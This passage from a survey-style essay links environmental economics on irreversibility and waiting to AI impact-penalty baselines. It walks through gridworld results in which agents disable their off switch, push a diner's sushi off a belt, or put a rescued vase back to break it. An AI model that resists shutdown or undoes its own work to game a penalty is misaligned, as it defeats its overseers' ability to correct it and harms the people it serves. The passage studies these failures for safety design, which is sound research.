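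The result fits badly with Pindyck's general claim that ordinary analysis has two opposite biases, one from sunk costs and one from sunk benefits. In this model, ordinary analysis has only the first bias, so an analyst who ignores the possibility of waiting may act too soon but never too late. The same was true of the plant in the previous section when it had no resale value.

The reason is that the authority cannot remove an emitted ton from the air, whatever it later learns. When harm is proportional to the stock, the damage from that ton also doesn't depend on how many others are there, so only its average future harm matters. News is valuable for decisions that are still open, and the only open decision in the model is when to spend the 2 billion.

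Pindyck also considered harm that rises with the square of the pollutant stock. The threshold then depends on the current stock, and a larger stock means acting sooner. He found that uncertainty still enters through the same multiplier. This result is best taken as an approximation, because his solution treats $A$ as a constant and then gives it a value that changes with the stock.

### When the amount of pollutant is uncertain

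In another version of the model, the authority knows the harm but cannot predict the stock. Random shocks add or remove pollutant, and their typical size over a year is $\sigma$, now in millions of tons. The harm again rises with the square of the stock. If it were proportional to the stock, the shocks would not affect the decision. The threshold for acting is now a stock, $M^*$. In Pindyck's example, emissions are 0.3 million tons a year and ending them costs 4 billion dollars.

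With $\sigma = 1$, the authority should act when the stock reaches 6.74 million tons if the pollutant never decays, and 13.05 million if 2% of it decays each year. With $\sigma = 4$, the thresholds are 16.21 and 25.75 million tons. So the authority should act at a much smaller stock if the pollutant is permanent, but more uncertainty means a longer wait in both cases.

It would be easy to read the gap between 6.74 and 13.05 as the value of early action under uncertainty. Most of it has another source. Imagine that there are no shocks and the authority simply picks the best date. It should act when the harm from a little more delay equals the interest it saves by postponing the cost, which happens when

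$$M^* = \frac{rK(r+2\delta)}{2\theta\beta E_0}.$$

If nothing is uncertain, Pindyck's numbers give a threshold of 5.33 million tons without decay and 10.67 million with it, a gap of 5.33 million tons. Uncertainty adds about 1.4 million tons to the threshold in one case and 2.4 million in the other.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, later modeled a pollutant that never decays, with both the harm and the stock uncertain. Once the stock was large, its random movements hardly affected the decision, because a few more years of emissions changed the stock by only a small percentage. Uncertainty about the harm mattered much more, because it affects the harm from every ton at once.

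### One large commitment and many small delays

Pindyck attributes the lopsided result to the difference in size between the two possible mistakes. Adopting the policy commits the authority to a future path of lower emissions and its full cost, while waiting another month adds only that month's emissions before the authority can decide again.

His example shows how much these differ in size. At 20 dollars a ton, a year's delay releases 300,000 tons, each doing harm with a present value of 333 dollars, for a total of 100 million dollars. The delay also saves 80 million in interest on the cost. The net loss is 20 million, which is little to pay for another year in which the harm might fall and make spending 2 billion unnecessary. If the pollutant never decays, the same delay has a net loss of 70 million, and waiting is barely worth it.

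The argument depends on the cost being sunk. Suppose the authority could rent the control equipment for 4% of its price each year and stop at any time. A year of abatement would then be as small a commitment as a year of pollution. The rent would be 267 dollars for each ton prevented, so the authority should start as soon as the harm reached 16 dollars, the ordinary threshold. Pindyck thinks real policies are seldom like this. He cites the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, as a policy with lasting commitments, and says governments find it hard to change a policy once it is in place. He also concedes that treating the whole cost as sunk may be extreme.

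The argument also depends on the delay being short, as Pindyck's 2001 paper shows with a two-date version of the model. The authority can act now or in ten years, when the harm will become either 10 or 30 dollars with equal chance and stay there. The other numbers are the same as before. Waiting is better by 87 million dollars with 2% decay, but acting now is better by 162 million with 1% decay. Yet if the authority can act at any time, the threshold at 1% decay is 26.7 dollars, so it should wait when the harm is 20.

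One important difference between the two versions is the ten-year delay, during which the authority lets out 3 million tons before it can reconsider. If the same news arrived after one year, waiting would be better by about $200 million, even with 1% decay. The spread of possible harms also matters. If the harm could turn out to be $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, waiting ten years is better at either decay rate.

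Pindyck then let the authority cancel the policy after ten years and recover part of its cost. If it can recover less than 62.5%, it would never cancel, even if the harm turned out to be only 10 dollars, so the option to cancel makes no difference. If it can recover 90%, acting now is better by 98 million dollars, because the commitment is smaller, even though the pollutant still decays at the original 2%.

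### Cutting emissions a little at a time

The policy in the model is all or nothing, but a cautious government could start with a small cut in emissions and add to it later, which seems to avoid the large commitment. Pindyck tested this by letting the government reduce emissions continuously, with each further ton costing more to prevent than the last.

The multiplier is still $\gamma/(\gamma-1)$, but each ton of annual emissions now has its own threshold, equal to its ordinary threshold times that multiplier. The authority makes each cut when the harm reaches that cut's threshold. A small cut costs little but is still permanent, and the authority compares it with a delay that is small in both size and duration.

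Pindyck simulated this 10,000 times at each volatility tested, from 0 to 0.15, with the harm growing by an average of 1% a year. Without uncertainty, the authority immediately cuts emissions from 300,000 tons a year to about 70,000, then gradually to zero. With more uncertainty, it makes a smaller initial cut, and average emissions remain higher after twenty years.

A related version allows one cut but lets the authority choose its size. Uncertainty makes the cut later but deeper. With no uncertainty, the authority acts when the harm just passes 12 dollars and begins with almost no reduction. With a volatility of 0.045, it waits until the harm reaches 17 dollars and then cuts emissions from 300,000 tons to about 111,000. The harm is greater by the time it acts, so more of the expensive reductions are worth making.

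### Models in which uncertainty favors acting

Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, found that more uncertainty can justify acting sooner, whereas in the models so far it always meant more delay. Like Pindyck, they considered an uncertain stock of pollutant and a sunk cost of cutting emissions. In their model, the authority dislikes risk, and the harm it suffers rises faster than the stock. When the uncertainty is small, adding a little more can raise or lower the threshold for acting, and tends to lower it when cutting emissions is cheap compared with the harm. When the uncertainty is large enough, the authority should act at once, however little pollutant there is.

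The results differ because the two models treat shocks to the stock differently, although both have an uncertain stock and harm that rises faster than the stock. In Pindyck's model, the shocks are the same size whether the stock is large or small, so cutting emissions doesn't reduce them. The extra harm they cause on average is the same with or without the policy, and it cancels out of the comparison. In Saphores and Carr's model, the shocks grow with the stock, so cutting emissions reduces both. The larger the shocks are relative to the stock, the more harm the policy prevents, while its cost stays the same.

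Saphores and Carr's result is therefore a good reason to act, but it is mostly not an option value. It comes from a higher average harm, which an ordinary analyst would also find by averaging the harm over all possible stocks instead of calculating it for the average stock. They show that using the average stock can be a serious mistake, since in one of their two versions, with a 2% discount rate, even very low volatility justified immediate action.

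Pommeret and Prieur changed a different assumption of Pindyck's main model, that emissions stay fixed until the authority acts. In their model, society chooses its emissions all along. Emissions are useful in production and can never be negative. Society can also pay a one-off cost, proportional to the stock, to bring the pollutant down to the level it wants.

There are now two options to preserve: adopting the policy later, as in Pindyck's model, and polluting more later, which society gives up ton by ton as it emits. The second gives lasting pollution an option value of its own. If the model leaves out adopting the policy, the best level of pollution is the ordinary one multiplied by $b/(b+1)$, where $b$ is a positive number that falls as uncertainty rises. This factor is below 1, so it makes society hold back from polluting, whereas Pindyck's multiplier is above 1 and makes society hold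 back from paying to stop.

With both options in the model, more uncertainty makes society wait for greater harm before adopting the policy, but also pollute less before then. Pommeret and Prieur find that the best level of pollution is below the ordinary one if the policy costs more than about 10 dollars a ton, and above it if the policy costs less. Their calibrated cost, from a 2007 version of Nordhaus's climate model, is 27.28 dollars, so it would have to fall by more than half to reverse their finding of lower pollution. That finding probably also depends on the policy being available only once, since they expect that repeated clean-ups would make pollution less of a problem.

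Their calculation partly weakens Pindyck's conclusion, because lasting damage can create an option value when the authority can still choose how much to emit. But even in their model, uncertainty delays the large sunk payment.

### Catastrophes and tipping points

Pindyck's argument about small delays depends on no single month of emissions doing much harm. That may be wrong if the environment has a tipping point, a level of pollution beyond which the damage suddenly becomes severe.

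In his 2006 survey, Pindyck describes two models of this kind. Clarke and Reed (1994) considered a catastrophe that could strike at any moment and would permanently reduce everyone's welfare to zero. If its probability does not depend on pollution, people should pollute more now, because they may not be around to suffer the later harm. If the probability rises steeply enough with the stock of pollutant, they should pollute less, because this gives them more time before the catastrophe. If the probability rises only slowly, it could be best to pollute either more or less.

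We can see the first of these results in Pindyck's formula. A fixed 2% chance each year that everything ends has the same effect as adding two percentage points to the discount rate, which in his example raises the threshold from $32 to about $57. A catastrophe that nobody can influence is therefore a reason to spend less on the future, however terrible it would be.

Tsur and Zemel (1996) assumed instead that the disaster happens when the stock reaches an unknown critical level. According to Pindyck, this leads to very cautious behavior, and the best policy keeps the stock within a fixed range. Comparing a large commitment with a small delay no longer works here, because another month's emissions might bring the stock to the critical level and cause a large loss that the authority cannot reverse.

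Pindyck notes something similar in fisheries. When a fish stock is small, a run of bad luck can wipe it out, so greater random variation in the stock is a reason to catch fewer fish.

In these models, a tipping point can reverse the case for waiting, but they don't establish that one exists. Pindyck points out that the modelers mostly assumed the catastrophe instead of inferring it from evidence. Studies that left catastrophes out generally favored moving slowly, while those that included them favored stricter policy. Anyone applying either result has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is and how strongly it depends on the stock, and in 2006 Pindyck thought economists and scientists knew very little about either.

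### Pindyck's assessment in 2020

More than twenty years after the working paper, Pindyck concluded in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change* (2020) that the net effect of the two irreversibilities is ambiguous. He did not use his earlier threshold to resolve the ambiguity. He cited his own model, along with those of Kolstad and the Ulphs, as illustrations of the problem rather than as guidance for governments.

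Pindyck gives an example with two dates, forty years apart. On each date, society can spend 6% of its income to cut emissions from 10 units to 2. The pollutant is equally likely to be harmless or to do serious damage, and society finds out which before the later decision. If half of the early emissions disappear within the forty years, cutting them now reduces the expected loss by 4.5% of income, less than the 6% cost, so society should wait. If none of them disappear, the reduction is about 7.5%, and society should act. If the cost is then raised to 8%, the two choices are roughly equal.

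Pindyck takes this to show one irreversibility outweighing the other. But if society knew it would never find out whether the pollutant was harmful, its first decision would be the same as when it expects to find out. With half the emissions disappearing, its best plan would be to spend nothing now and 6% later. With none disappearing, it would be to spend 6% both times. The example therefore shows that lasting pollution does more expected damage, as the 1998 formula also did, and not that the prospect of learning changes what to do today.

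Gaps in the evidence better support his conclusion that the answer is ambiguous. Nobody knows what an 80% cut in emissions would cost, or how much damage a given amount of warming would do. Waiting may not help, since uncertainty about how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet increased between the IPCC's 2007 and 2014 reports. Pindyck still thinks scientists will probably understand the climate considerably better in twenty years, but he expects a good deal of uncertainty to remain about the twenty years after that.

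Pindyck also gives more weight than before to insurance as a reason to act early. In a damage formula he made up to illustrate this, 2°C of warming would cost 4% of income. A one-in-two chance of 4°C and a one-in-four chance of 8°C, with no warming otherwise, both average 2°C, but their expected costs are 7% and 10% because damage rises faster than temperature. People who dislike risk would pay more than the expected cost to avoid it. This would be true even if they expected to learn nothing and could undo all their spending, so the value of insurance is separate from option value. Pindyck thinks the insurance is probably worth a lot, but he doesn't estimate its value because nobody knows the true damage formula or how much risk society is willing to bear.

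## How the choice of baseline hides the losses caused by doing nothing

In the economic models discussed so far, the pollution that escapes while the authority waits counts as a cost of waiting. The economists disagree about the size of that cost, but they all include it. For a low-impact agent, the cost of waiting is often zero, because designers usually use the state that doing nothing would have produced as the baseline. If the agent does nothing while something is being destroyed, the destruction is in both the actual state and the baseline, so the comparison doesn't count it.

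### Three baselines

Write $s_0$ for the state in which the designer switches the agent on, $s_t$ for the actual state at time $t$, and $s'_t$ for the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compare three choices:

- The starting-state baseline is $s'_t = s_0$.
- The inaction baseline is $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, the state that would now hold had the agent done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, the state that would now hold had the agent done nothing instead of its last action.

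The number in brackets is how many steps the agent follows its own policy before it stops acting.

"Doing nothing" can mean that the agent is never switched on, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low impact artificial intelligences* (2017), or that it is running but always chooses the noop, as in the work of Krakovna and colleagues. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that these can differ, because a machine may affect its surroundings just by being there. For example, a robot standing idle in a corridor still blocks it.

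When the agent is the only source of change, the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same, as in Arrow and Fisher's valley. The two baselines differ once the world also changes in other ways, such as people eating or a pollutant building up.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency*. They describe choosing among the three baselines as choosing an assumption about what keeps the world suited to people's goals. A designer who uses the starting state relies on the initial arrangement of things, while one who uses the inaction baseline relies on the processes already under way. The stepwise baseline is for a designer who also expects those processes to respond to the agent, as people do when they work around a machine.

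### Measuring the deviation

The designer also needs a measure of how far the actual state is from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues start from the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right].$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma_r$ below 1, a state counts for less the longer it takes to reach. With $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is undiscounted, and in a deterministic environment it is 1 if the agent can reach $y$ from $x$ and 0 if it can't.

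The simplest measure, unreachability, is the difficulty of getting from the actual state to the baseline:

$$d_{UR}(s_t;s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t;s'_t).$$

Unreachability reaches its maximum of 1 with the first irreversible change, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this problem in a small grid where a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. On the short route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box sideways and can still move it back, but doing so leaves the agent on the wrong side of the box. Neither route lets the agent restore the original state exactly, so unreachability was 1 for both, and the agent took the short route with every baseline.

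Relative reachability avoids this problem by counting all the states that the agent can no longer reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} \max\{0,\; R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s)\}.$$

The sum runs over all $n$ possible states. Two vases, each whole or broken, make four states. With both whole, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks one, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 3/4.

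Attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces the states with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of other goals. Each goal is a reward function $r$, and $V_r(s)$ is the most reward of that kind the agent could collect starting from $s$. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use,

$$d_{AU}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|.$$

The two formulas also differ in how they treat gains. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, because the maximum turns any gain into zero, while attainable utility uses the absolute value and so penalizes a gain as much as a loss of the same size. A designer can combine either treatment with either measure, and Krakovna and colleagues tested all the combinations.

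### Why doing nothing is free

Suppose the agent has chosen the noop at every step, in a world without chance. A two-line argument then gives its penalty:

1. Under both inaction baselines, the baseline is the state that the noop produces, so $s'_t = s_t$.
2. Therefore $d_{UR} = 1 - R(s_t;s_t) = 0$, and every term in $d_{RR}$ and $d_{AU}$ is the difference between a number and itself, which is also 0.

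Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty is zero on any step where the agent does nothing, whatever it did earlier and however many states it can still reach. An agent could start with a thousand options, do nothing while all but one disappear, and never receive a penalty.

In Turner and colleagues' version, doing nothing incurs no penalty even when outcomes are random. They compare the expected value of each goal after an action with its expected value after the noop, and the two are equal when the action is the noop. They present this as an advantage of their baseline, which "ensures that not acting incurs zero penalty". It is an advantage when doing nothing is harmless, because the agent then always has a safe option.

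### A burst pipe

In an invented example, a pipe behind a wall is about to burst and soak two paper records. The agent can drill through the wall now and close a valve, which saves the records but ruins the wall, or it can do nothing. The wall is either whole or drilled and each record is either dry or soaked, which makes 8 states. All the damage is permanent, and reachability is undiscounted. The pipe bursts before the agent can make a second move, so the two inaction baselines are the same.

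At the start, the agent can reach 6 of the 8 states. These are the present state, the state with a whole wall and two soaked records, and the four states with a drilled wall. It can't reach a state with a whole wall and exactly one dry record, because the burst soaks both.

If it drills, it can reach the four states with a drilled wall, since it could still soak either record itself. If it does nothing, both records are soaked and it can reach only two states, one with the wall whole and one with the wall drilled later. Doing nothing therefore closes off more than drilling does. The penalties for one time step are:

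| Baseline | Measure | Drill | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Relative reachability, losses only | 1/8 | 0 |
| Inaction | Relative reachability, all changes | 4/8 | 0 |
| Inaction | Unreachability | 1 | 0 |
| Starting state | Relative reachability, losses only | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| Starting state | Relative reachability, all changes | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| Starting state | Unreachability | 1 | 1 |

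Compared with inaction, drilling loses one state, with an intact wall and two soaked records. It also gains three states, with a drilled wall and at least one dry record. A penalty on losses alone is therefore 1/8, while a penalty on all changes is 4/8, three quarters of which is for saving the records.

When the baseline is the starting state, drilling has the lower penalty whether or not gains count. Without discounting or chance, an agent can never gain access to a new state, because any state it can reach later was already reachable from the start.

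Counting states is a crude measure of what matters here, but attainable utility gives the same pattern. Suppose there are three goals, one for keeping each of the two records dry and one for keeping the wall whole. Each goal scores 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if not. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty for drilling is 1/3 if only losses count and 1 if all changes count, while the penalty for doing nothing is 0. Under the starting-state baseline, the penalty is 1/3 for drilling and 2/3 for doing nothing.

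The contrast grows with the amount at risk. With ten records there are 2,048 states. Doing nothing then makes half of all states unreachable compared with the starting state, but its penalty under the inaction baseline is still 0. The penalty for drilling is 1/2,048 if only losses count, but still 1/2 if all changes count.

How the agent behaves also depends on its reward. With a penalty weight of $\beta$, it will drill under the inaction baseline if the designer rewards saving the records by more than $\beta/8$ (losses only) or $\beta/2$ (all changes). If the reward is only for some other task, the agent will let the records soak. It would probably do the same with no penalty at all, since drilling takes time and earns no reward, but the inaction baseline adds a penalty for drilling. The starting-state baseline would give the agent a net incentive of $\beta/4$ to drill, even though its reward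 does not mention the records.

In the single-plant version of Kolstad's problem, the authority should build now if the permanent damage it might regret, $6m$, is greater than the money it might regret, $4(1-s)$. Suppose a designer gives an agent this decision and measures the penalty in money. If the baseline is inaction, a penalty on losses counts the wasted money but not the damage. This leaves out Pindyck's sunk benefit, which biases the agent against building, as he said it would bias an ordinary analyst. A penalty on all changes is worse, because cleaner air is also a change from the baseline. It adds $6m$ to the case against building, so the more permanent the pollution, the larger the agent's penalty for preventing it.

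### The diner's sushi

These results seem to favor the starting-state baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues rejected it because of its effect in Sushi, an environment from a set of small grid experiments from 2018 and 2019.

A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's moves, and a hungry person at the end of the belt waits to eat it. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and two routes of equal length lead there. On one route, it steps into the sushi's square and pushes the dish off the belt, so the person gets nothing. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, meaning that the agent stops a process it did not cause and should have left alone.

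Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes and received a score from 0 (interference) to 1 (the desired route), averaged over 20 runs. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to prefer either route and happened to leave the sushi alone most of the time. With either inaction baseline, agents scored close to 1 under every penalty. With the starting-state baseline, agents scored 0 under both the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties.

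The reason is the same as for the pipe. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can't reach any state in which the sushi exists. This counts as a loss relative to the starting state, and the agent can avoid it by taking the dish away. A smaller penalty weight would not have helped much, since the routes are equally long and even a slight penalty decides between them. Unreachability did not cause interference, but only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always 1 and did not affect the choice.

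Turner and colleagues found the same problem in a test where a pallet moves towards a person. Of the seven agents they compared, only the one with a starting-state baseline blocked the pallet. They also mention the hands of a clock, whose ordinary turning moves the world away from its starting state.

Eating the sushi and soaking the records are the same kind of event in terms of reachability, because in both cases something other than the agent permanently removes options and the agent could prevent it. People want the diner to eat and don't want the records to get wet, but the list of reachable states doesn't include these preferences. The starting-state baseline counts both losses, while the inaction baselines count neither.

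In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, an online post under the name Vika (2020), Krakovna wrote that the baseline is there to filter out effects that the agent did not cause. A reader asked whether the penalty should depend on whether the default outcome is good or bad. Krakovna replied that specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which these methods try to avoid. She compared doing nothing to never being deployed, and said that if someone dies while the agent is not in use, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

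Measuring an agent's impact against what would have happened if it had done nothing is reasonable when people want most of the processes around it to continue. An agent in a busy kitchen could do a lot of damage by trying to keep everything as it was in the morning. But in an empty archive with a leaking pipe, the do-nothing baseline discourages the agent from stopping the leak, because it counts the change as impact.

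### The off switch

A penalty on gains seems hard to justify given the burst pipe example, where counting gains quadrupled the total penalty for saving the records. Turner and colleagues admit that it looks odd, since nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to do what people want. They include it because people also need to be able to correct the agent.

Suppose an agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch. An inaction baseline compares each outcome with one in which the agent is off and can achieve almost nothing. Relative to that baseline, disabling the switch gives the agent many more options and takes hardly any away. A penalty on losses is therefore close to zero, whereas a penalty on all changes is large because staying on is very different from being off.

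In Krakovna and colleagues' version of this test, the episode ends before the agent reaches its goal unless it disables the switch. With the inaction baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses and left it alone when the penalty counted all changes. Krakovna and colleagues did not test the stepwise baseline here, but Turner and colleagues did, with attainable utility, and found the same pattern. Their agent had to compare outcomes several steps ahead to leave the switch alone, since a version that looked only one step ahead disabled it even when all changes counted.

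This is good evidence that loss-only penalties have a gap, because it follows from the arithmetic and two groups found it. It is weaker evidence that counting all changes closes the gap in general. Krakovna and colleagues note that their result does not hold in another test environment, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. Whether the agent disables the switch can therefore depend on how the programmer represents being switched off.

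The two papers report different results for the starting-state baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiment, no agent with that baseline disabled the off switch, which they suggest was "probably because this is an irreversible action". In Turner and colleagues' experiment, the agent disabled it unless the penalty weight was so high that it would never have finished the task anyway. Turner and colleagues attribute this to how their penalty handles delayed effects. The pipe example gives another reason to expect their result. Being switched off closes nearly all the agent's options, just as the burst closes options on the records, and a starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for letting either happen. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, the episode ends at shutdown, so the agent may never have been penalized for the options it lost.

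Another way of penalizing inaction has the same problem. A reader of Vika's post suggested comparing each possible outcome with the current state, so that letting a pedestrian die would count as a larger change than braking. Turner replied that he liked the idea but that it creates strong incentives to avoid shutdown. The agent is on now and could stay on, so letting someone switch it off would count as a large change.

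Saving the records and disabling the switch both keep open options that would disappear if the agent did nothing, so a penalty that discourages one tends to discourage the other. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty on all changes can hinder desirable change more than a penalty on losses does. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that discovers how to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while doing its other work. It should do so, but a penalty on impact discourages it. If the penalty counts only losses, it may be zero, but the agent still has no reason to remove the gas.

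### Letting gains offset losses

So far, a gain has counted as either zero or a cost. It could also cancel a loss. Drilling then has a penalty of 1/8 − 3/8 = −2/8 under the inaction baseline, which is a small reward, and doing nothing still has a penalty of 0. The agent now prefers to drill, by the same margin of 2/8 as under the starting-state baseline.

The margins agree because the baseline no longer affects the choice. With simple subtraction, the value of the baseline state enters the penalties for drilling and for doing nothing in the same way, so it cancels when the agent compares them. A zero penalty for inaction therefore causes problems only when combined with a rule that ignores gains or penalises them.

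However, simple subtraction would reward the agent for having more options than it would otherwise have, which gives it a reason to take the sushi off the belt and to disable its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues raise a similar objection to rewarding "empowerment", a measure of how much control an agent has over its environment. They also point out that a measure of total control can miss a loss that comes with an equal gain. If the agent replaced the sushi with a vase, its control might stay the same, and it would receive no penalty for the diner's lost meal.

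Lindner and colleagues conclude that the designer has to say which effects are good and which are bad. Attainable utility allows this, since the designer can choose the goals and their weights. But choosing them well is close to the original problem of writing a complete reward, and Lindner and colleagues consider it unsolved.

### Baselines in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still commonly uses inaction as the reference. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) prices the risks of an agent's actions much as an insurer would. It counts an action as having a side effect if two conditions hold. First, the action must change the likely state of something named in the contract, such as a database or a bank account, compared with a null action. Second, the agent must be unable to reverse the change freely and at once, within the contract's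 time and cost limits. A payment or a sent email can meet both conditions. Doing nothing can't meet the first because it is the null action, so the framework puts no price on an agent letting the deadline for an insurance claim pass.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses the inaction reference to judge results rather than to train the agent. It defines "baseline value" as the value, by the designer's true preferences, of what would happen if nobody deployed an agent, and calls performance below that value detrimental. An agent that did nothing while the pipe burst would score exactly the baseline value, so its performance would not be detrimental, however valuable the records were. An agent that saved the records would score higher if people cared more about them than about the wall. The definition counts gains in full, which is easier to do in a definition than in a training signal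 because a definition can refer to preferences that nobody has yet written down.

Whatever the designer chooses as the reference counts as zero harm, and the reference need not be inaction. If a designer using the method in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* chooses a treatment that doctors already give as the reference, withholding the treatment can count as harm, and giving it counts as none.

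The most direct recent test is in Tong, Lu and colleagues' *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025). They based it on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent moves around a small grid containing vats, some with a person trapped inside. It earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.01 for each step. The penalty uses a stepwise inaction baseline and counts only losses, averaged over a set of random goals.

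In one layout, the occupied vat stood on the shortest path to the goal. An agent with only the task reward freed the person in 98.7% of episodes, but by accident, since it smashed empty vats in its path too. With the penalty added, it freed the person in 0.3% of episodes. In a layout where the rescue required a detour, the agent never freed anyone, with or without the penalty.

Tong and colleagues then added a reward for improving the other person's prospects compared with the noop. The agent estimates these prospects from its own experience, which includes having been stuck in a vat. With both the penalty and this reward, it freed the person in 99.8% of episodes in both layouts, and it left the vats whole when nobody was inside and it could go around them. The noop still had a penalty of zero and earned nothing, but a gain to someone else now counted in favour of acting.

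*RLVP* similarly recommends pairing each of its rule-based penalties with a credit for doing what the rule requires. Agents trained without that credit and without a few scripted examples of compliance did not reliably learn to finish the task while keeping the rules.

A different baseline would not have solved Tong and colleagues' problem. The person is already in the vat at the start and never moves, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same, and smashing the vat is a loss against either. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ignoring gains can prevent a rescue, but it doesn't test a loss that grows while the agent waits, or a process like the sushi belt that people want the agent to leave alone. Rewarding gains to other people may be safer than rewarding the agent's own options, since disabling an off switch does not in itself help anyone else. Tong and colleagues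 did not test this, and an agent that misjudged what the diner wanted might still take the sushi away.

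## Offsetting: when undoing one's own work is right and when it is not

With an inaction baseline, an agent that prevents a loss can incur a larger penalty the longer the rescued object survives, because the object remains a difference between the actual state and the baseline. The agent can remove that difference by undoing the rescue. Krakovna and colleagues use "offsetting" to mean acting to bring the world back towards the baseline after an earlier action moved it away.

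### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested for offsetting with a conveyor belt like the one that carried the sushi, but with a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. Each episode lasts 20 steps, and there is no penalty for moving. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off and then stay put.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1, so it nearly always left the vase safe. With the inaction baseline and certain penalties, the score fell to 0. Those agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt, where it broke.

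Putting the vase back increases the agent's total return because the agent receives the reward only once, while the penalty recurs at every step where the actual state differs from the baseline. Suppose that 15 steps remain after the vase breaks in the baseline, and that the agent would need five steps to put the vase back and let it break. With a reachability discount of 0.99, the unreachability of the baseline is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05, at each step. Leaving the vase safe for all 15 steps therefore adds a penalty of about 0.74 times the penalty weight $\beta$, most of which the agent avoids by putting the vase back promptly.

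A larger reward would not help, because the 50 points are in both totals. Nor would a smaller penalty weight, because even a tiny penalty determines the choice when moving loses no points. The agents broke the vase even with the best weight that Krakovna and colleagues tried.

Lindner and colleagues trace the problem to what designers usually leave out of a reward. People want the vase off the belt so that it will stay whole, but the reward is only for removing it, and the penalty counts the vase's later survival as impact.

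Not every penalty had this effect. The table shows what the agents did under the inaction baseline:

| Measure | Losses only | All changes |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, discounted | Put the vase back | Put the vase back |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | Left it safe | Put the vase back |
| Attainable utility, discounted | Left it safe some of the time | Put the vase back |

With unreachability, as with loss-only relative reachability, agents put the vase back with discounting but left it safe without it. Krakovna and colleagues think attainable utility probably gave mixed results because learning did not converge. They left out undiscounted attainable utility for a similar reason.

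Undiscounted loss-only reachability avoided the problem because an agent holding a whole vase can still break it. The agent can therefore reach every state that the baseline can, and the penalty is exactly zero. With discounting, the broken-vase states count as slightly less reachable because getting to them takes time. If gains count, the penalty also includes all the whole-vase states, which are no longer reachable from the baseline.

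An undiscounted measure avoids this problem, but it ignores every change that the agent could eventually reverse, however long that would take. For example, an agent could carry all the furniture in a house up to the attic without penalty, as long as it could carry the furniture back down. Krakovna and colleagues say that a designer who also wants to penalize reversible changes needs the stepwise baseline.

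With the starting-state baseline, agents kept the vase safe under every penalty, because it was whole at the start. The same baseline had made agents take the diner's sushi.

### Charging each action once

The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, at the same step as it receives the reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is and incurs no penalty, while putting the vase back would count as a new change. With this baseline, the vase stayed safe under every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested.

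However, a simple stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a vase on the belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. Immediately after the action, the vase is still whole. By the time it breaks, the agent's last action was a different one, and the vase would have broken without it too, so the agent never receives a penalty for the breakage.

Inaction rollouts are meant to fix this. The designer uses a model of the environment to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, starting once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. The penalty then compares the two predictions. Turner and colleagues compared them at a single future step, which misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues instead averaged over all future steps, with less weight on distant ones:

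$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_x\big(s^{(t)}_{t+k}\big).$$

Here $V_x$ is the reachability of one state or the value of one goal, $s^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the predicted state after $k$ steps of doing nothing, and $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor. The penalty is the difference between the two averages, summed over all states or goals.

If the broken vase removes half the agent's options and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a break after two steps gives a penalty of 0.5 × 0.99², or 0.49. A break after 100 steps gives 0.18. The formula still penalizes delayed damage, but less, as a discount rate does in the economic models.

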